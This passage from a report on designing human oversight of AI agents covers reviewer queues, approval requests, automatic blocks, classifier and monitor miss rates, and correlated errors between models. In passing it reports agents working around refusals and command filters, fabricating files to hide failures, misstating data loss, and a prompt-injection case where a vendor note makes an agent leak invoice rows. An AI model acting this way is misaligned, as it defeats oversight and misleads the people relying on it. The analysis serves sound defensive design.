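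Whatever people are capable of when fresh, a company can overload them by sending too many requests. Suppose it runs 50 agents on various jobs, each agent makes 20 tool calls an hour, and a rule sends 10% of the calls to a person:

50 × 20 × 0.10 = 100 requests an hour

At two minutes each, these requests take 200 minutes, or the full time of 3.3 reviewers. All of these figures are illustrative.

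Three reviewers working without a pause can answer 90 requests an hour, so the queue grows by 10 an hour and reaches 80 by the end of an eight-hour day. Four reviewers can keep up, but they are busy 83% of the time. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes. A fifth reviewer cuts the wait to less than half a minute.

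If the company employs only one reviewer, that person has 36 seconds for each request. They can clear the queue only by reading less, and the log will then show that they answer promptly and approve nearly everything. It will also show who approved any harmful action that gets through. The Straits Times cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this position, the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. If the company disciplines the reviewer, the next one will still have only 36 seconds for each request.

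Sending fewer calls to review has two benefits. Suppose one call in 10,000 is harmful, and the company can narrow its review rule and still send every harmful call to review.

| Share of calls sent to review | Requests an hour | Reviewers needed | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 3.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 50 | 1.7 | 1 in 500 |
| 2% | 20 | 0.7 | 1 in 200 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.3 | 1 in 100 |

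The narrower 1% rule saves time and makes harmful requests a larger share of those reviewed. Under the 10% rule, each of four reviewers would see one harmful request in about 40 hours on duty. Even the 1% rule only raises the share to the level at which people searching the luggage images missed 30% of the tools. Sending reviewers fewer requests therefore helps, but it doesn't eliminate the tendency to miss harmful requests because they are rare, which is one reason to add planted errors to the queue.

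No real rule will send every harmful call to a person while filtering out 90% of the harmless ones. A designer who narrows the rule should sample the calls that no longer go to a person and check them for harmful ones.

### Fewer requests

The company can start with the calls that need a decision before they run. If 0.8% of its agents' calls were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, 50 agents would make eight such calls an hour, and one reviewer could answer them in 16 minutes. The real number may be higher, because Anthropic had Claude classify the calls from limited context and people disagree about what counts as reversible. The company should use its own ratings, which should also cover severity and reach.

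Reversible changes can wait for review until the end of a task, as file changes do in YoloFS. But people could be tempted to skip the review when a single "accept all" button covers 50 changes, just as they are with 50 prompts, so the list should either be short enough to read or show deletions first.

For the migration, a few checkpoints use people's time better than scattered requests. An agent that works for eight hours at 20 calls an hour makes 160 calls. Under the 10% rule, a person would review 16 of them, spending 32 minutes on small decisions with little idea of how they fit together. In about the same time before step 7, an engineer could run the comparison and look for applications that still use the old tables.

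When requests arrive faster than people can answer them, the agents should wait. The company can set a limit, say five unanswered requests for each reviewer, above which agents pause at the next safe point. The software should treat an unanswered request as refused. Pausing can cause problems, as it did during the outage in the earlier example, so the company should approve a few urgent actions in advance, such as revoking a stolen credential.

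### Limits on duty and rotation

The decline Mackworth found within half an hour suggests short periods of duty. European aviation-security rules normally limit people who watch X-ray images of luggage to 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes of other work. A reviewer on that schedule is available for 40 minutes in each hour. The 200 minutes of work in the example would fully occupy five people, leaving no spare time for busy periods.

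No experiment with agents has established the right limit for approval requests. A limit on the number of requests may work better than a time limit, because the testers in Anthropic's study did worse after 50 prompts, however long those had taken. At 25 requests an hour, a reviewer would reach 50 after two hours. The company could start by giving reviewers a break every half hour and switching reviewers after 50 requests, then adjust both limits if tests show that catch rates fall earlier or later.

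Rotating between reviewing and other work also helps reviewers keep their skills. The Straits Times notes that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally so that they still can when the automation fails. Engineers who review migrations should also carry one out from time to time, on a copy if necessary. Someone who has recently written a comparison query is more likely to notice that the agent's query leaves out unpaid orders.

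Changing reviewers too often would cause the loss of awareness that rotation is meant to prevent. An engineer who takes over between steps 6 and 7 has a few minutes to learn what the previous one learned in a day. It is better to rotate between migrations and keep the same people for both checkpoints of a run. If a handover is unavoidable, the new engineer should rerun the comparison, because the earlier engineer's notes would only give that person's view.

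Rotation won't help if every reviewer is doing another job at the same time. Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency to competing tasks, so the person on duty for step 7 should have no other work during that half hour. This takes little staff time for a checkpoint that comes up once in a migration. It would take a great deal for 100 requests an hour, which is another reason to have fewer requests.

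### Automatic blocks

Some actions should never reach a reviewer, because the only acceptable answer is "no". In the migration, the agent has no reason to delete a backup, change its own permissions or send customer records outside the company. A tired reviewer might approve a request to do one of these, so the company should remove the agent's ability to do them and notify an engineer if it tries.

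The block has to apply to the outcome, because agents look for other ways to reach it. Zhong and colleagues found that a filter on rm, the usual Linux command for deleting files, left several alternatives open, including a Python function. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another method, and he couldn't tell whether that method respected his refusals. Limiting the database credential's permissions blocks the outcome whichever command the agent tries, as long as the agent can't reach a more powerful credential, like the stray token at PocketOS.

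Rules that users write for themselves may not be enough. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants set in advance blocked less overreach than asking them to approve each action or having a model review the actions. The participants had set most of their rules to "ask me", and when the agent asked, they usually approved the overreach. The rules for the migration should therefore say "never" or "always" wherever the answer is already clear, and someone responsible for the database should write them before the agent starts.

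A classifier can handle actions that are neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden. In Anthropic's study, its classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in real work. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code changes as permission to overwrite their history.

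The study suggests that ordinary prompts won't get people to catch what the classifier misses. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of them, or 5%. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, as the marking faults were in the Lego experiment. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

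Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is compatible with the 13.6%, which measures how people treat one prompt among many. An engineer who spends half an hour deciding on a single deletion, with a record comparison to run and no other work, faces very different conditions. No published study has measured how much better people review an agent's work under those conditions, so the company running the workflow has to measure this at its own checkpoints.

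## Write approval requests a person can judge

An engineer with half an hour and no other work can still approve the wrong deletion if the request omits key facts. "Clean up the legacy tables?" doesn't specify which database holds the tables, whether an application still reads them, or whether another copy exists.

A request should show the action, its actual target, its effect, how much of that effect someone can undo, what has already happened, and the evidence. In earlier failures, some of this information was wrong or missing. The PocketOS agent guessed its target, and the Replit agent described a recoverable loss as final. In the example of three deletions that removed every copy of the data, no request listed the copies already deleted.

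The agent shouldn't fill in these facts itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results. Ordinary software can copy the database's identifier, the record counts and the log into the request unchanged.

### Show the observed value

Degani and Wiener examined airline checklists and found that many let pilots answer "set", "check" or "completed". They recommend answering with the actual value whenever possible. They quote a pilot's report of taxiing out late at night with a tired, rushed crew. The first officer normally entered the takeoff speed in the autopilot at this point, but this time left the landing speed there. When the checklist reached airspeed, the crew looked at the display, the setup seemed normal, and the pilot answered "checked and set". They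 noticed the wrong speed only during the takeoff roll. The pilot suggested answers such as "Altimeters 30.10", which take no longer to say than "checked".

A pilot who has to state a value is more likely to look for it, but may also recite a familiar value from memory. On Delta Flight 1141, the first officer answered the flaps item with "fifteen fifteen green light" in less than a second, although nobody had extended the flaps. Pilots told Degani and Wiener that they often recited checklist answers from memory. The most useful values to ask for are therefore ones that change from run to run. An engineer will soon type "production" without looking, but has to look up the number of customers or the time of the last order.

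The request should also make a wrong target easy to recognise. Doctors face a similar problem when they enter an order in the wrong patient's record. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients and found fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph. The photograph took doctors no extra time. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that in a children's hospital system, the odds that someone would withdraw an order and enter it again, a common sign of a wrong-patient error, were 40% lower with a photograph. Both results are associations, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways.

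Recent activity can help identify a database. A busy production database probably received an order within the last minute, while a test copy probably didn't.

### Four ways to present a request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how much a reviewer needs to see. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by seeing the file's history.

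The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six that broke the user's restriction, for a total of 960 decisions.

- The short description gave only a brief account of the action.
- The exact details added the specifics of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- The chronological log added the user's original restriction and every earlier event in order.
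- The consequence view presented the same facts as the log, but organised them around the result. It quoted the restriction, stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and linked that statement to the events behind it.

The consequence view didn't label any request as a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the result with the restriction.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
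|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The log and the consequence view contained the same facts, so comparing them tests only how the facts were organised. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the consequence view. After statistical adjustment, the consequence view reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Better organisation probably helps, but the study was too small to confirm this. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 37 when the consequence view replaced the short description, and the log alone reduced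 them by 27.

Even with the consequence view, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either interface. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram of which files came from which might work better.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than a reviewer would see at work. If 1 request in 100 were unsafe and reviewers behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the consequence view would take about 28 extra minutes per 100 requests, stop 0.3 more unsafe requests and block about six more legitimate ones. The added time and wrongly blocked requests outweigh the benefit for routine file edits, but an extra 17 seconds is trivial when reviewing a deletion that could cost $500,000.

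The volunteers always saw correct facts, but in real use monitoring software has to find them. In a separate test with 120 violations, the researchers' monitor detected 107, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. It caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier events, but only 64% when part of the record was missing. A reviewer who trusts a confident but incomplete summary could be worse off than one with no summary. The researchers haven't tested whether people would notice the mistake. They recommend linking each claim to the recorded events and clearly marking any missing evidence.

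Their monitor also did much worse when it couldn't see the user's restriction. It caught only 38% of the violations that depended on earlier events, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 legitimate cases. This result is about software, but a person who sees only "this action is sensitive" has the same difficulty, because many sensitive actions are what the user wanted. The request should therefore quote the restriction word for word. An approval should cover only the details on the screen, so that the agent has to ask again if it changes the file or the recipient.

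### What current products offer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval constantly or to leave decisions to an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control.

ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve such actions in advance. They couldn't set any permissions in its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI's Codex let users switch automated review on or off, but only for all the tools in a session at once.

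A setting's name can also be misleading. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner also found no way within Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when the user reopened it. The researchers couldn't inspect the software's internal rules, and some details may be out of date because these products change quickly.

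A company can test its own agent in a few minutes by having it attempt a harmless action that should trigger an approval request, then withdrawing the permission and having it try again.

Twelve of the research proposals reduce the work of setting permissions, eleven define the rules formally, and twelve enforce them without relying on a language model's judgement. None fully combines all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

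### Rules written in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives the full results of the experiment in which rules set in advance blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

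One group approved or refused every action. Another group saw only the 10 actions a model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Total time per person |
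|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The agent still completed 94% of the required actions when every action needed approval and 97% under automated review. Completion was also high with user-written rules. Those rules cut the number of requests, but writing them took time too, so the time saved was too uncertain to count as a benefit. After adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action. Their 14.5-point gap with automated review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

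Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. People who wrote rules approved 67% of the overreach requests they saw, while the group asked to approve every action approved 40% of the same actions.

Selection could explain part of this difference, because people who chose "never" blocked those actions automatically and didn't receive requests about them. But it can't explain all of it, since 60% of overreach went ahead under user-written rules even counting the automatic blocks. People who wrote their own rules may have relaxed because they thought the rules were protecting them, though the experiment can't confirm this. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

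An "ask" rule therefore protects only as well as the request it produces. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, yet people who saw every request approved 40% of the overreach. In the study of four interfaces, reviewers who saw exact details without the restriction or history approved 43% of unsafe requests. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison of the two figures, but both results suggest an accurate description of the action isn't enough.

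Software could also learn to answer for the user, which could spare people many routine questions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the decisions of 205 people to build a system that predicted whether a user would share data, and it was right 85.1% of the time. But even a system that predicted people's approvals perfectly would approve the overreach that they let through, so it shouldn't decide step 7.

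### Questions that make people think first

Mitchell and colleagues propose interrupting quick approvals. A reviewer could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The software could also require explicit verification before a serious action and offer alternatives instead of a single recommendation. They argue for these measures but don't test them, and they acknowledge that users may dislike them.

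Forcing people to think has had mixed results in experiments. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that making people commit to a judgement first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in single decisions. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. But three ways of forcing people to think failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and worked especially poorly for those who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

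The wording of the question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and others did both or neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which question works. The researchers also warn that combining the questions may be ineffective or even harmful, so it may be better to ask one good question than several.

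Software can check facts about a database deletion, unlike a writing plan, which has no single correct answer. The reviewer could predict how many records the command will delete, and the software could compare that prediction with the actual number. A wrong prediction would show that the reviewer has misunderstood the action. A written reason is easier to fake, because someone who has approved 50 requests can paste the same sentence every time. Short experiments can't show whether a question still makes people think after months of use, and the pilots' recited answers are a reason to doubt that it does.

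Some software makes people type the name of whatever they are about to delete. This prevents a stray click from deleting it, but if the name appears in the request, a person can copy it without considering whether it is the right target. A better check is for the reviewer to enter the identifier that the owner recorded after step 1, and for the software to compare it with the connected database's identifier. That still wouldn't reveal missing records.

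These measures also take time. If a question adds 30 seconds, asking it 100 times an hour would take up 50 minutes of a reviewer's hour. Asking it only before steps 6 and 7 takes one minute per migration and makes answering it less likely to become a habit.

### Two requests for step 7

Suppose that the migration ran on a Monday and the agent is ready to delete the old tables a week later. A poor request might read:

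> The migration was successful and all checks passed. OK to clean up the legacy tables? Approve / Deny

A better request would look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete three tables: customers_old, orders_old and addresses_old. |
| Target | Production database 7F3A-91C2. The owner recorded 7F3A-91C2 after step 1. Last customer order: 12 seconds ago. |
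| Restriction | "Do not delete the old tables if any customer or unpaid order is missing from the new ones." |
| Effect | Removes the only original records of 300 orders from last Monday, placed between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. |
| Undo | Impossible for those 300 orders. The 9 a.m. backup contains the older records and restored successfully today at 1:40 p.m. |
| Already done | The script that ran in step 6 is the version tested in step 5. The agent renamed the old tables last Monday. The remaining copies are these tables and the 9 a.m. backup. |
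| Your result | How many customers did your own comparison find missing from the new tables? |
| Evidence, shown after you answer | Missing customers: 0 of 200,000. Missing unpaid orders: 0. Failed attempts to read the old tables: 0. Not tested: the quarterly tax report, which hasn't run since the migration. Links to the queries and logs. |
| Decision | Delete the three tables permanently / Keep them for another week |

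"Clean up" could mean anything from moving the tables to destroying them, and "legacy tables" could include a table that an application still uses. The better request uses the word "delete" and lists the three tables. If the agent adds a fourth, the approval no longer applies and the agent has to send a new request.

The poor request doesn't identify the database. The better one puts the identifier from the live connection beside the one the owner recorded, so a mismatch would be easy to see. The time of the last order helps the reviewer recognise the production database, even if they don't remember the identifier.

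Quoting the restriction gives the reviewer the standard the owner set before step 6. The effect and undo lines show that the backup doesn't cover everything, whereas a reviewer who read only the poor request might assume it did.

A reviewer who joins at step 7 can see from the history that the tested script is the one that ran, and which copies remain. These facts come from the log, not the agent's recollection.

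Like "checked and set", "All checks passed" doesn't show which checks ran or what they found. The better request gives the numbers and links to the queries, so the reviewer can see whether a query left out unpaid orders. The software hides these figures until the reviewer enters their own result, which keeps the check independent. The second checker would instead be asked for the result of the 50-customer sample.

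The choices in the better request describe what will happen, whereas a reviewer can easily click "Approve" or "Deny" without rereading the question. One of the listed choices is to keep the tables for another week, so a reviewer with a doubt doesn't have to reject the whole migration.

In this case the reviewer should keep the old tables. The tax report hasn't run since the migration, so a week without failed reads can't show whether the report still needs them. Someone can run the report that afternoon, and if it fails, restoring the tables' names will take seconds.

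## Choose who acts and who checks

In the request for step 7, an agent proposes the deletion and people judge it. The company could instead have a person do the work and an agent check it, have both do the work separately, or have a second agent check the first. These arrangements differ mainly in who sees whose work, and when.

| Arrangement | What each party sees | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
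| Agent alone | The agent sees the task. People see only the log, afterwards. | Computing time | Nobody notices an error that produces no error message. |
| Agent acts, person checks | The person sees the agent's finished work. | The person's review time | The person accepts a plausible answer, or misses what the agent left out. |
| Person acts, agent checks | The agent sees the person's finished work, and the person then sees its comments. | The person's full working time, plus time spent on false alarms | The agent adopts the person's mistaken assumption, or the person dismisses a correct warning. |
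| Both work independently and compare | Neither sees the other's answer until both have finished. | The whole job twice, plus time to settle differences | Both misread the same request, or the person gives way when the answers differ. |
| Second agent checks the first | The second agent sees the first agent's work, and sometimes its reasoning. | More computing time | Both agents make the same mistake. |

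People often have the agent do the work and a person check the result, because reviewing looks quicker than doing the work. This works less well when the danger is that the agent left something out.

### What a person stops looking for

Suppose an engineer has to list the ways the migration could lose data. If the agent first supplies ten items about scripts and backups, the engineer may check them carefully, find all ten correct, and never think of the quarterly tax report.

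*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) is named for this narrowing of a person's thinking and proposes four causes. The AI's list suggests which kinds of problem are relevant. Checking the listed items takes time the person could have spent looking for others. People doubt findings the AI didn't make. Managers shorten the schedule because the draft arrived in minutes.

The paper assigns a number to each cause and multiplies them. A person working alone finds 85% of the problems, and the AI finds 65%. After reading the AI's list, the person can think of only 80% of the possible problems, spends 30% of the effort looking beyond the list, keeps 70% of the findings that the AI lacks, and has 60% of the usual time. The person then finds less than 9% of what the AI missed (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.086). Together they find:

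0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

That is 17 percentage points worse than the person working alone. Siddique compares this arrangement with three others. In the formulas, h is the share of problems that a person finds alone and a is the share that the AI finds.

| Structure | Who does what | Formula | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI writes the list and a person reviews it. | a + (1 − a)sh | 68% |
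| Independent analysis | Three people and the AI write separate lists, and a lead analyst combines them. | 1 − ρb − (1 − ρ)(1 − h)ᵏ(1 − a) | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | People do the analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references it. | h(1 − εδ) | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | A person writes a list and the AI then looks for gaps. | h + (1 − h)v(1 − r)a | 90% |

The other symbols are:

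- s (0.10) is the share of their ability that people keep after reading the AI's list.
- k (3) is the number of people. ρ (0.3) is the weight given to shared blind spots, and b (0.4) is the chance that everyone misses a problem because of one.
- ε (0.03) is the chance that the AI's clerical work affects the analysis, and δ (0.5) is the share of problems this touches.
- v (0.7) is the share of the AI's additions that the person accepts, and r (0.3) is how far the person's list restricts the AI's search.

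Siddique chose these percentages for illustration, not from an experiment, and says that no standard method exists for measuring them. The paper does cite data on related questions. In one field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. In another study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA analysis. Neither result measures how many missing hazards a reader fails to think of.

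The arithmetic also has errors. Siddique states that serial dependency matches a person working alone once the AI finds 74% of the problems, but the paper's formula gives 84%. The 88% for independent analysis depends on having three people. With one person, the formula gives 84%, slightly less than that person finds alone, which is impossible because the combined list includes everything on the person's list. Independent analysis still ranks above serial dependency, because three reviewers who read the AI's list first would find only 73%.

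Human-initiated exploration looks best partly because its 90% result doesn't account for time pressure, which Siddique says affects the person's first pass. If rushing made the person miss 15% of what they would otherwise find, the result would drop to 81%. In the serial arrangement, cutting the reader's time to 60% would also lower the result, to 83%, even if the AI's list had no influence on them. A company that adds an agent should therefore keep the person's time the same until it has measured the effect.

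### Two layers of protection

Radpour (2026) is much more optimistic, arguing in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that even a mediocre AI system makes laboratory work safer, because a hazard gets through only if both the person and the AI miss it. If the person finds 80% of hazards and the AI finds 70%, both miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3), so together they find 94%.

Multiplying the two miss rates assumes they are independent. The first row below comes from Radpour, and the others apply the dependence formulas from nuclear plants to the same two parties.

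| Dependence | AI misses a hazard the person missed | Both miss | At least one finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6% | 94% |
| Moderate | 40% | 8% | 92% |
| High | 65% | 13% | 87% |
| Complete | 100% | 20% | 80% |

If the person keeps finding 80% of the mistakes, the AI still helps in every row but the last. With no dependence, the person's rate could fall to 33% before the pair did worse than the person used to do alone. With high dependence, it could fall only to 69%, and someone who expects the AI to catch mistakes might easily relax that much.

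The table also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning. If they acted on 70% of those warnings and the misses were independent, the pair would deal with about 90% of hazards instead of 94%. The calculation ignores the effects of false alarms.

Radpour concedes that human and AI errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, but claims that they stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises. The paper doesn't measure this correlation. It cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is good evidence that a person and an AI can do better together, but not that their errors are independent.

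Radpour's AI works alongside the person, while the AI in Siddique's worst case writes the list that the person reads, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Radpour's 94% is most plausible when the person finishes before seeing the AI's answer.

### Putting the skilled person first

Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, also favour having the person go first, for a different reason. They simulated a person and an AI that each make a series of decisions, scored 1 if good and 0 if bad. The next decision is good if the average of the recent ones is at least 0.5. The simulated person's average gives more weight to later decisions, while the AI's weights them all equally.

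Suppose the last four decisions were good, good, bad and bad. The AI's average is 0.5, so its next decision is good. The person's weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so their weighted average is (1 + 2) / 10 = 0.3 and their next decision is bad.

Whoever goes second starts from some of the other's decisions. An AI that goes second therefore tends to continue a person's good start, while a person who goes second soon loses the benefit of the AI's. When a high-performing person went first, the average joint score was higher than the best score with the AI first. But when the person started poorly, the AI continued the failures and did slightly worse than an AI that ignored the earlier decisions and chose at random.

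These results follow largely from the assumed difference in memory. The simulation does not penalise searching, leaves out the confident, systematic errors that language models make, and never has one party check the other's work. The comparison also favours the human-first order, because it selects runs in which the person's stage went well and counts that stage towards the joint score. Sen and Jakkaraju describe no similar selection for the AI-first order.

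They add a demonstration with data on 33,860 company mergers and acquisitions. In the expert-first version, knowledge of the field determined which variables a statistical program could use to predict how share prices would react. In the machine-first version, the program searched all the variables, and a statistical filter stood in for the person who would choose among the results. Nine of ten expert-first models predicted later deals better, three of them by a statistically significant margin. None did better than assuming the past average. Because no person chose among the results in the machine-first version, this is weak evidence about how people and AI should share work.

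Having the person go first still makes sense when they know something the agent doesn't, as the database's owner does in step 1. If the person knows less than the agent, going first may only give the agent a bad starting point.

### Why the cheapest assignment can be dangerous

Doing the work first takes more of a person's time than reviewing it, so a company may choose whichever arrangement costs least. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model that choice. In their model, an AI can carry out several steps in a row while a person checks only the final output. If the output is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. When one check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected time is:

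t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

Their example has three steps, labelled A to C here.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check the AI once | AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, A and B take less work by hand and C takes less with the AI, for a total of 35.4. Giving all three to the AI and checking only the output of C takes 15.6 (4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9)). The AI therefore gets step B, even though it fails there 70% of the time, because it is reliable on A and C, and stopping for a person between them would take more work than repeating the chain.

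This is a sensible way to produce a report, because a bad draft only wastes time. But each attempt at the chain has a 26% chance of success, so on average about three attempts fail before one works. The model includes only the time spent on those failures. If each one also did harm worth more than about 7 units, doing A and B by hand would be better. The agent also can't try again if the failed step deletes customer records.

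Like Zhou and colleagues' schedule, the model assumes that the person recognises every failure. If the person missed one failure in ten, more than 20% of the outputs they accepted from the long chain would be wrong, compared with about 1% if the AI did only step C.

Demirer and colleagues also compared their predictions with data on real occupations and business processes, and found that AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighbouring ones. Step 6 of the migration is next to a trial run that an agent handles well, so the company could easily give the agent step 6 as well for convenience. The company should first decide which steps need a person because of the possible harm, then minimise the cost of the rest.

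### Whether a second agent makes the same mistakes

A second agent is much cheaper than a second person, but it adds little if it repeats the first agent's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard (13% expected by chance) and 60% of the time on the smaller one (33% expected by chance).

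Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, so pairing the two most accurate models may give a less independent check than expected. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

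Newer tests support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

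Studies of code are closer to the migration script. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

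In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and many of their programs failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake of using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

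Majority votes of three programs still reduced average failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method, but one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387. Voting easily removes that program's unusual errors but can't remove an error that two of the three programs share. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

None of these studies had one agent review another's work during a live procedure. A reviewer might do better than these figures suggest, because recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding it, or worse, because the first agent's explanation can be persuasive. It is safest to give the second agent a different task. For the migration, it could write tests from the change request without seeing the script, so that a disagreement between the agents shows up as a failed test.

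### What Article 14 requires

For some systems, the law limits the choice of arrangement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a legal expert's account of the rules. Oversight must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. Oversight takes place while the system is in use, and the person responsible must be able to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output. The developer decides which measures are appropriate. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

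Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, including in cases where a false match could lead to an arrest.

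These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

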